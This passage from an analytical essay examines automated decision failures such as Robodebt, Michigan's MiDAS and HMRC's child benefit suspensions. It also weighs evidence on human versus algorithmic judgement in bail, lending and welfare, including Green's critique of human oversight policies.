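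For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully declaring no income while on benefit.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | A$0 each | A$26,000 |
| What the average shows | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |

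The system infers that she failed to declare A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in total. Suppose, to simplify the benefit rules, that she received A$500 a fortnight and should lose 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$150. The system would then calculate that she had been overpaid A$425 a fortnight and bill her for A$5,525 that she does not owe.

A man who earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights and hid it while on benefit would have the same annual total and the same declarations as her. Nobody could tell from these figures that he owes the money and she doesn't. If a person was on benefit all year and declared nothing, the annual total does prove that some income went undeclared, because it must have come in some fortnight. Even then, it does not show how much the person owes. If they earned the A$26,000 in six fortnights, they should repay six payments,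 or A$3,000, but averaging would give a debt of A$11,050.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission into it, points out in Austaxpolicy that it therefore doesn't work for many people without standard full-time hours. It is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

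Compliance officers used to investigate discrepancies and contact the people concerned, but the department's Online Compliance Intervention removed that step from 2016. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that in this phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". The department sent out unreviewed debts based on wrong or misapplied data. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging "patently unreliable" when officials used it without other evidence.

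The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to disprove the debts the system generated, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to demand those documents itself. If the woman in the example could not find a payslip, perhaps because the café she worked for had closed, she would owe A$5,525 even though the department had no evidence of what she earned in any particular fortnight.

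The absence of staff does not explain all of this, because an officer who had only the average could not have corrected it. BTW Media distinguishes several versions of the programme, beginning with a manual one in 2015 and ending with versions that involved more staff. Yet the government kept raising debts solely on averages until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

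The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, though it comes from a government whose political opponents ran the scheme. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the department had illegally collected more than A$1 billion. In 2020 the government settled a class action with refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

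The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and that departments publish their business rules for experts to examine. It also recommended that the agency normally not collect a debt while the person disputes it. Under that rule, the woman with the café job could have disputed her debt without having money deducted from her income.

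### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency took people out of its fraud decisions at about the same time. The recession after 2008 had pushed the state's unemployment rate to 15.3 percent and left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided fraud cases by itself and also reviewed claims up to six years old.

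Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015. The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had added large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against the system's contractors, claimants alleged that the system had treated people who did not answer an online questionnaire as guilty and had spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter of a year. The second practice would be Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale.

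Michigan found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong. By early 2017, with reviews still under way, it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The 93 percent error rate does not prove that reviewers would have caught the mistakes, because the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff. But it does show that a system can be wrong in nearly every case for almost two years without anyone stopping it.

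The errors came to light through appeals, lawsuits and audits. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure alone would overstate the error rate, but the state's own review gave nearly the same result. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

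Compensation came slowly and did not reach everyone. The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds, but Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* cites Democratic legislators who said that families had meanwhile lost their homes or gone bankrupt. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could claim money damages, and the state settled for $20 million, according to Michigan Public (2022). A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. The settlement covered people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 accused qualified. The average payment was therefore less than $2,500 before legal fees.

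### The UK's child benefit suspensions

HMRC's mistake is more instructive because the agency had tested its method and kept people involved. Parents who move abroad usually lose child benefit. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned those whose airline data suggested they had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office warned that the data could not establish residence on their own, partly because they include passengers who never boarded. Experienced staff therefore checked HMRC's payroll records for evidence of a continuing UK job before writing to anyone. They found that 61 percent of the claimants they wrote to were ineligible.

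HMRC extended the scheme in August 2025 and dropped the payroll check. It had planned to use experienced staff but had to use temporary staff, and it judged the check too complicated for them. The period examined also grew from twelve months to five years, and HMRC did not notice this until the rollout had begun. It suspended payments as soon as it opened a case, and many claimants received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 families.

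Some of these families had flown from Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the data showed them leaving the UK but not returning. Others had returned by ferry. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC also suspended benefit for some children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

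The National Audit Office traced what happened to the cases in the pilot and the rollout.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Cleared by other means | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC later cleared 14,156, or 59 percent, of the families whose payments it had suspended in the rollout. The National Audit Office's press summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives the number of eligible claimants as "over 8000", which seems to leave out those whom payroll records cleared. The counts of eligible and ineligible families are not exact. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,010 may have been eligible. It also began to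 accept confirmation by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,156 may have been ineligible.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had made each decision to suspend a payment. If so, a person was involved in all 14,156 mistakes. Staff had travel records that seemed to show emigration, and guidance on how to respond to them.

Claimants and journalists exposed the problem. Calls to HMRC about the scheme rose from 74 in the first week of September to 3,205 in the last week of October. HMRC had no targets for how it treated claimants, and such targets might have alerted it sooner. According to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, which first reported the Belfast cases, HMRC initially acknowledged 3,673 wrongful suspensions.

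HMRC then stopped opening new cases, ran a simpler payroll check, backdated the payments it restored and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It relaunched the scheme in March 2026. The new version uses data on ferries and trains, checks payroll at the start, and gives claimants at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. HMRC opened only 50 cases a week at first, and no error rates for the relaunch have appeared yet.

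### Thin credit files

A credit score based on data with no false entries can still be a poor guide to whether someone will repay. Blattner and Nelson linked credit reports for 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. Among people with one or two accounts, a score had a 72 percent chance of ranking someone who repaid above someone who defaulted. Among people with ten to fourteen accounts, the chance was 85 percent. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as other applicants to have only one or two accounts.

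Noise here means the random gap between a person's score and her real creditworthiness. It can produce unequal refusals even when two groups are equally creditworthy. A careful lender who gets a noisy score gives it less weight and relies more on the group's average:

estimate = average + *w* × (score − average), where *w* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *N*)

*V* is the variance of real creditworthiness within the group, and *N* is the variance of the noise. Suppose creditworthiness in both groups averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 55 or more. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 for people with thick files and 11 for people with thin ones. Blattner and Nelson estimated the same ratio, 2.2, between minority and other mortgage applicants.

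| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the score (*w*) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Estimate for an applicant who scores 60 | 58 (approved) | 54.5 (refused) |
| Share of the group approved | 29% | 23% |

With perfect information, the lender would approve 31 percent of each group. Instead, two people with the same score get different answers because the lender has less reason to trust one of the scores. The lender is not prejudiced and has used the information it has correctly. Noise hurts the thin-file group in this example because the lender's standard is above the average. If the lender approved anyone estimated at 45 or more, it would accept a larger share of the thin-file group than of the other. In the mortgage data, lenders approved only about 35 percent of minority applicants, so noise mostly worked against them.

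Groups also differ in average risk, and Blattner and Nelson used a model of lenders' decisions to separate that difference from the noise. They estimated, as the last section noted, that equally precise scores would close about half the gap in approvals, which would raise the approval rate for minority applicants by eight percentage points. Nearly half of that increase came from fewer refusals of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. The gains for low-income applicants were smaller. The exact figures could be off because the simulations assume lenders make no excess profit and the researchers inferred race from names and addresses.

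They also tried to fix the scores with better statistics, but training a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight made almost no difference.

Lenders' records also do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson dealt with this by checking whether those applicants kept up with their car loans and credit cards. They also studied whether borrowers near the cut-off repaid the extra loans that banks made shortly before regulators examined their lending in poorer areas. A single bank does not have these data, so it may keep refusing good borrowers without seeing evidence of its mistake. A refused applicant also builds no new credit history, so her next score is likely to be noisy too.

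### Why a reviewer needs information from elsewhere

The honest woman and the dishonest man in the Robodebt example have the same income total and the same declarations. A reviewer who sees only those figures must treat them alike, so she will be wrong about one of them, however clever and conscientious she is. More time or the authority to overrule the system would not help her. The HMRC staff were in a similar position with two mothers who had each booked a flight out and had no recorded flight home. One had emigrated, and the other had returned by ferry.

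Reviewers can catch some errors from the file alone. They may notice that a child was born after the supposed absence, or that a part-time cleaner apparently earned A$260,000. But a computer can compare two dates as well as a person can, and a reviewer who notices that the cleaner's salary is implausible still doesn't know what the cleaner earned. To correct the record, she has to ask someone or look somewhere else.

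The other source helps only if it can be right when the system is wrong. An airline's records would not help HMRC much if they came from the same unused booking, whereas payroll records come from an employer who knows whether the mother turned up for work. California's rules partly address this by requiring a reviewer to analyse other relevant information along with the system's output. Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania could compare a risk score with callers' accounts of the family, and they were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong.

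The affected person is usually the best source of information. She knows that her child fell ill at the airport or that her job ended in December, and she often has a document to prove it. She also has a reason to lie, so an agency can't believe her without evidence. HMRC may have cleared some ineligible parents when it accepted their word over the telephone. The better method is to ask her for evidence she could not easily fake, such as a bank statement showing groceries bought in Leeds.

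An agency can prevent many more mistakes by asking claimants for proof early. Suppose the invented welfare agency writes to all 5,850 flagged claimants before it stops any payment, and eight in ten of the 4,950 wrongly flagged claimants reply with proof. It would avoid 3,960 mistakes. If it stopped the payments first and one in ten of the wrongly flagged claimants appealed, it would correct only 495 mistakes, after those claimants had missed their rent. These response rates are assumptions, but people are surely more likely to answer a question than to start an appeal.

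Asking first also costs money, because ineligible people are paid for longer. For HMRC the cost would have been modest. The benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so an extra month for the 9,010 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1 million if each had one child. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, and it could have tried to recover the extra payments. The case for asking first would be weaker for a larger benefit, or for organised fraudsters who disappear once they receive a letter.

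Some people will not reply whatever the agency does. They may have moved, be in hospital or fear official letters. If the agency treats silence as proof, it repeats the mistake that critics attributed to MiDAS. HMRC added follow-up calls and texts in its relaunch, which take little effort compared with the harm of wrongly stopping a family's income.

### Would better records do more than reviewers?

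Opponents can accept all of this and still object that the remedy is better data. A payroll check would have spared 5,327 families, 38 percent of those HMRC wrongly suspended, without asking them anything. HMRC also added ferry and train data and excluded children born after the absence, and a computer can do both. The department could avoid Robodebt's central error by comparing declarations with pay for the same fortnight, now that Australian employers report wages to the tax office every payday.

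The objection is largely right that agencies should fix the data first. It makes little sense to hire reviewers for flags that a check against a second database could quickly remove. An agency that can check payroll records and doesn't is causing harm that later review can't fully undo.

But the HMRC figures also show the limits of such checks. The other 8,829 families whom HMRC cleared had to prove their eligibility in some other way. The newer checks would have removed some of them in advance, though nobody has published how many. Payroll records don't cover the self-employed, and HMRC has looked at border, tax and credit reference data but has not yet found another source that reliably shows who lives in the UK. Each new database can also introduce errors, since any match could confuse two people.

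Someone also has to decide that a check is worth having. HMRC already had documents describing the gap in its data on routes through Ireland, but staff removed the payroll check at a working-level meeting without formally assessing the risk. Better records would have prevented the errors, but it was telephone complaints from thousands of parents that persuaded HMRC to restore the check and use the records it already had.

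Better records may not exist for people with thin credit files. Someone who has never borrowed has no repayment history for a lender to find in other databases, though the lender can ask for other evidence, such as years of rent payments. Blattner and Nelson found that the gap in wrongful refusals between groups widened when they removed everything except the credit score from their model. The removed information included both facts that software can process, such as the size of the loan compared with the value of the house, and whatever a loan officer learns from talking to the applicant. Their result therefore supports using more information, but not necessarily having a person collect it.

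The same is true of the argument from independent information in general, which requires an agency to ask the affected person and take her answer seriously before it acts. If she uploads a payslip, software can read it and compare it with her declaration. A human reviewer is harder to replace when she sends evidence that no form was designed for, such as a boarding pass that was never scanned and a discharge letter from the hospital nearest the airport.

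## The view that human judgement makes decisions worse

What happens to the mother with the unscanned boarding pass depends on who opens her letter. One officer may ring the airline, while another may close the case because forty more files are waiting. Some opponents of human review think such differences are normal. They argue that people decide inconsistently, often less accurately than a simple formula, and with prejudices that are hard to detect. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument". They consider it far too optimistic about machines that make decisions about people, but a good deal of evidence supports it.

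### How much human decisions vary

Two judges may give different sentences for the same crime, and one judge may be harsher on Monday than on Wednesday. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in people's judgements, much as statisticians use it for random error in a credit score. Sunstein summarised the book's message on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains as "wherever there is judgment there is noise and more than you think".

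The podcast cites a 1981 study that gave about 200 judges the same 16 hypothetical cases. All the judges agreed on prison in only three of them. In one case the average term was 8.5 years, but at least one judge chose life. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* describes a sentencing study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. If sentences follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. For a defendant whose average sentence is seven years, about a third of judges would then give either less than four years or more than ten.

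Hypothetical cases leave out the hearing, but judges' decisions vary in real cases too. Big Brains mentions one asylum judge who admitted 5 percent of applicants and another who admitted 88 percent. The reading list for Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds* includes "Refugee Roulette", an article on such disparities by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two co-authors. The two percentages probably exaggerate how much the outcome depends on the judge, because they look like opposite extremes and because a judge who hears mostly applicants from a peaceful country should refuse more of them. Still, differences in caseload are unlikely to explain a gap of 83 points.

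The evidence that one person's judgement varies from day to day is weaker. Big Brains cites a study of 1.5 million judicial decisions in which judges were harsher after the local football team lost. Researchers can find odd patterns by trying many variables on a very large data set, and the effect on any one sentence is probably small.

Noise causes errors even when officials are right on average. For judgements of the same case, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

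mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose that many claimants in identical circumstances each owe the invented welfare agency €1,000. Its officers demand €50 too much on average, but the amounts vary widely. A computer system always sets the amount €80 too high.

| | Officers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | €50 | €80 |
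| Noise | €100 | €0 |
| Mean squared error | 12,500 | 6,400 |

The system has about half the officers' total error, although it is more biased. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues on similar grounds that algorithms prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors by eliminating noise. But under the system claimants would overpay by an average of €80 instead of €50, which the squared errors do not show.

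A scoring formula gives the same answer for the same data every time. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an employer who gives a model the same CV twice may get two different assessments.

An institution can also reduce noise without a computer. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend averaging several independent judgements, which divides the noise by the square root of their number. Averaging the sentences that four judges wrote down separately would cut the typical gap from 3.5 years between single judges to 1.75 years between panels, at four times the cost. If the judges talked first, the gain would be smaller, because later speakers tend to follow earlier ones.

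Guidelines are a cheaper way to reduce noise. Midwives and doctors use the Apgar score, which adds up points for five signs of a newborn's health, and Sunstein says they would disagree far more if someone simply asked them whether the baby was well. The US sentencing guidelines that Huq discusses also reduced noise. According to Big Brains, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than other judges did while the guidelines were binding, and the gap doubled afterwards. In psychologists' comparisons since the 1950s, simple formulas have often matched or beaten experts. In a psychiatry experiment that Barot describes, clinicians made poorer treatment choices than a machine-learning system when measured against the judgement of a panel of experts, although that standard was itself a collective human judgement. Sunstein does not want algorithms to replace human judgement everywhere.

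### Bail decisions in New York

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares New York judges with an algorithm that makes the same prediction. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities.

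The obvious objection is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jailed people for good reasons that never reached the records, such as threats made in the courtroom, the algorithm would release dangerous people and its designers would not notice the mistake. The researchers partly addressed this by relying on the courts' almost random assignment of cases, which gives strict and lenient judges similar defendants.

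Suppose two groups of judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judges release 900 defendants, of whom 180 commit crimes. The strict judges release 800, of whom 140 commit crimes. The researchers can calculate what would have happened if the lenient judges had also jailed the 100 released defendants whom the algorithm considers riskiest. If 60 of those 100 committed crimes, then 120 of the remaining 800 did, which is 20 fewer than among the 800 the strict judges released. The researchers know these outcomes because all 900 defendants were actually released.

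Sunstein's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports that the strictest judges could have achieved a 75.8 percent larger reduction in crime, with the same number of people in jail, if they had focused on the riskiest defendants. Alternatively, they could have kept the same reduction while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people. Sunstein blames "Current Offense Bias", in which judges give too much weight to the present charge and so underestimate the risk from a defendant with a long record who is arrested for something minor.

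This method shows that an algorithm could make better choices about which additional defendants to jail. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judges had jailed, so the largest simulated gains still depend on estimates. Other economists have estimated that a sophisticated bail algorithm in New York would discriminate against Black defendants even without data on race. Kleinberg and his colleagues don't really contradict this, since they showed that an algorithm can reduce disparities, but one designed only to predict crime may not.

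The evidence also doesn't show that most judges are bad at predicting misconduct by defendants. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in these predictions, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*. The true share may be much higher, but this estimate is a weak reason to remove every judge from bail decisions. A judge who sees the algorithm's score and can depart from it may also do better or worse than a judge or an algorithm alone.

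### Lenders and lending algorithms

Lending offers better evidence because researchers can sometimes decide at random who handles an application. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 car-loan applications to human or machine underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The machine's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The published version adds that people did as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on complex ones. This is a strong result for the lender, but the machine also charged higher interest rates, so its decisions were not obviously better for borrowers.

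The best evidence that automation can reduce discrimination comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. The government fixed the terms and bore the losses, so lenders had no financial reason to care whether a firm would repay. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace sent to lenders almost at random. Fintech lenders, which lend online and automate most of the process, treated Black-owned and other firms alike, while at conventional lenders Black-owned firms were 12.3 percent less likely to get a loan.

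Howell and colleagues also followed small banks that automated their processing during the programme. Compared with similar banks that did not automate, the share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points from 4.4 percent. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas. After the researchers allowed for the size, location and type of firm, the effect was 4.3 points, and it was larger in places with more racial hostility. One author works for a company that sells document-processing software, which is a reason for some caution.

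However, the software in this study mostly checked payrolls and income. It removed loan officers' discretion over whom to serve, and did not predict who would default. Where lenders do make predictions, the results are less clear. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid higher interest than equally risky white borrowers, costing them over $450 million a year in total. The gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at other lenders on mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies that buy most home loans, and smaller on some government-insured loans. Bartlett and colleagues had reported in a 2019 draft that fintech lenders do not discriminate in approvals, but an algorithm that approves people fairly can still overcharge them.

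Human prejudice may also explain less of the racial gap in mortgage refusals than supporters of this view assume. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that differences in credit scores, debt and other visible risks account for most of the gap. Risks that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least part of the remaining one or two percentage points. If so, taking loan officers out of mortgage approvals would remove a small injustice but leave most of the gap, which comes from differences in wealth and credit history.

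Most of these comparisons come from years when the economy was fairly stable, which favours algorithms that learn from past data. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared human and automated car-loan decisions before and after the pandemic began. At certain credit scores, a lender suddenly becomes much more likely to let software decide. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are otherwise alike, so a difference in their defaults shows the effect of automation. Default rates did not differ significantly before the pandemic, but automated loans defaulted more often after it began.

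Khoei found that human underwriters made smaller loans with shorter terms once the pandemic started. They also seem to have discounted credit scores inflated by temporary payment holidays and anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries. The software's decisions changed little until someone retrained it. The jumps occur at fairly high scores, so they provide little evidence about the riskiest borrowers. However, lenders that automated everything also did worse than lenders that used both methods, especially with people on low incomes. This is a job-market paper by one economist, and a pandemic is an extreme test, but welfare agencies also face smaller shocks, such as factory closures or changes to benefit rules.

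All the lending and bail systems above were built or trained for one task, with an outcome that somebody could later check. An employer who cites them to support using a chatbot to sort CVs is using evidence about a different kind of system. Hiring also lacks a clear outcome, because a firm, like a bank, sees results only for the people it accepts.

### Whether discrimination is easier to prove

A loan officer who refuses a Black applicant can usually give a reason that sounds legitimate, and may sincerely believe it. Nobody can check whether race affected her decision by having her decide the same case again with a white applicant and everything else unchanged. Researchers test for discrimination in hiring by sending employers matched CVs with different names. Each recruiter sees only one or two of them, so the results show discrimination across a job market but rarely by a particular person.

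Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, argue that an algorithm is easier to investigate than a person because somebody had to specify it, which leaves a record of what it predicts, which data it learned from and which variables it uses. An investigator can change an applicant's race or sex and rerun the system, as the CV audits did with names. She can repeat the test as often as she likes, without the defensiveness or changing memories that can affect a person's answers. They accept that algorithms as people now use them can increase the risk of discrimination, and they think the law must change before algorithms become easier to investigate in practice.

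Rerunning a system with a trait changed, however, shows no difference if the system never uses the trait. US lenders leave out race and sex to comply with the law, so an investigator needs another test. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that an American fintech platform had approved and priced without any human involvement. They compared the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender estimates everyone's risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to each group should earn about the same return after defaults. If loans to women earn more, the lender has charged women more than their risk justified.

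Loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and expected Black and male borrowers to be among the riskier, so its policy should have produced the opposite pattern. Coots and colleagues traced the gaps to a model that overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. They could correct both errors by adding race and sex to the model, but US law forbids lenders to do that.

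It would be very hard to audit a bank's loan officers this precisely. But the platform chose to share its data, and it still withheld its risk score, so the researchers had to train a substitute model on the same variables. They also had to infer race and sex from names. A rejected applicant has no such access, and the plaintiffs in the Workday case still have no data on age after three years in court. An algorithm is easier to audit than a person if the auditor has access to it, but without access it can be harder, because a claimant's lawyer can at least question a loan officer under oath.

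### Delay and the human alternative

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai (2022) think critics often compare algorithms with an ideal official who does not exist. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, they describe human decision-making as a kind of algorithm too, and a poor one, since people forget, tire and give in to their colleagues. They therefore want officials to ask, case by case, "what will work better", the new system or the existing process. In their view, a system needs relevant, up-to-date data and a goal that can be stated precisely, and the agency should then test whether the system does better than its staff.

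Their standard is fair and demanding. Michigan's fraud system would have failed it within weeks if anyone had compared a few hundred of its findings with those of an experienced investigator. An agency could compare a machine with its current staff, or with the same staff after giving them payroll data, a checklist and fewer files, which would often be a harder test for the machine.

Human decisions are also slow. Coglianese and Lai point out in *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that in early 2022 the US tax authority still had a backlog of up to 35 million returns from 2021 and planned to hire as many as 10,000 people to deal with it. While it lasts, a wait has much the same effect as a refusal. If the invented agency receives 1,000 new applications a week and its officers can decide 900, then after a year 5,200 people are waiting, and a new applicant waits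 almost six weeks for her first payment. If a system then approved the 300 clearest applications each week, the officers would have 700 new ones to decide and could clear the backlog in six months.

Some people never get a decision because nobody has time for their case. Lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program received 100 or even 1,000 times their normal number of applications and had to choose which to process. Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms sent to a conventional lender were 5.8 percentage points more likely than other firms to get no loan from any lender. At least some of those firms presumably lost out because an overworked bank put other customers first, and a rule requiring a human decision would not have helped them.

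This is a good argument for automatic approvals but a weaker one for automatic refusals, because a system that refuses people quickly also makes mistakes quickly, as HMRC did when it suspended child benefit for nearly 24,000 families in about three months. An agency can let software approve clear cases so that its officers have more time for the rest. Software that approves the wrong people still wastes public money, but the agency can check a sample of approvals afterwards without leaving anybody short of rent.

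### Repeated mistakes and other aims

A single system repeats its mistake in every similar case, like the model that assesses an applicant for fifty firms. This matters most where people can try again elsewhere. Suppose a creditworthy woman applies to five lenders, and the person deciding at each one has a 30 percent chance of wrongly refusing her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. Now suppose all five lenders buy the same score, which is wrong about only 10 percent of creditworthy people. Each lender wrongly refuses far fewer people, but 10 percent of creditworthy applicants can't get a loan from any of the five, about forty times as many as before. The true difference would be smaller, because human lenders read the same thin credit file and so their mistakes are not fully independent.

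Defenders of algorithms can reply that a repeated mistake is easier to notice and that a single correction fixes it for everyone. This is true when an agency looks for mistakes and wants to correct them. Robodebt's averaging was one simple error that people pointed out early on, but the government kept using it for years.

People also want more from a decision than accuracy. Kleinberg and his colleagues acknowledge that a judge may care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, neither of which an algorithm takes into account if it is designed only to predict offending of any kind. Barot makes a similar point about courts, which have to consider ethics, social circumstances and long-term consequences as well as probabilities.

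People who favour algorithms sometimes explain the public's preference for human deciders as a bias. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, use "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring people to algorithms even though algorithms generally do better. Barot describes an experiment on forecasting how well songs would do, in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts with up to twice the error rate. Only accuracy mattered in that task, so their choice was a mistake. A welfare officer, however, may have a good reason to depart from the most accurate answer. If she delays a suspension because the claimant would lose her home the same week, her decision will count as an error in a study that measures only overpayments.

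## The view that human review gives false assurance

An agency's records would show a human decision whether an officer used her judgement to delay a suspension so that a claimant could keep her home, or approved it without opening the file. Some critics think an officer who approves suspensions without opening the file does more harm than good, because her signature helps the agency defend a system that people might otherwise reject.

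### Green's argument

Green (2022) makes the fullest case that human review gives false assurance, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, court rulings, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

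Legislators let agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, but this protects the public only if that person can tell when the algorithm is wrong. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't. On this view, requiring oversight does little for the people affected, but it makes flawed systems look safe and gives an agency's leaders someone to blame when those systems fail.

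The third step rests largely on experiments, which the next section examines, but Green also gives a reason that doesn't depend on them. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". It is less serious when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, as HMRC's staff did when they looked at payroll records.

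Frequent overrides do not reassure Green either. He thinks, much like the EDPS, that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. This seems too strict when people overrule the algorithm to deal with exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as savings that came from a funeral payment.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his score from the risk tool COMPAS. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It added that Loomis's judge would have given the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, while one that does has the influence that worried the court. The court could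 coherently reply that a score may tip a close case without deciding it alone, but a judge can hardly know how much a score she has already seen affected her.

Whether human review seems worthwhile depends largely on what one compares it with. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers catch 30 percent of its 4,950 wrong flags, so that it wrongly suspends 3,465 people. Defenders of review will say that it spared 1,485 people. Green would say that the agency should never have used the system, and that the promise of review made it seem acceptable.

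Green shows that officials do defend their systems by pointing to human discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania said that its child-welfare tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. But he doesn't show that officials would have abandoned their systems without this defense. The lack of a human reviewer did not stop Michigan and Australia from accusing people of fraud or debt for years. *Loomis* is better evidence for Green, because judges could use the scores only if they kept their discretion.

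### Who takes the blame

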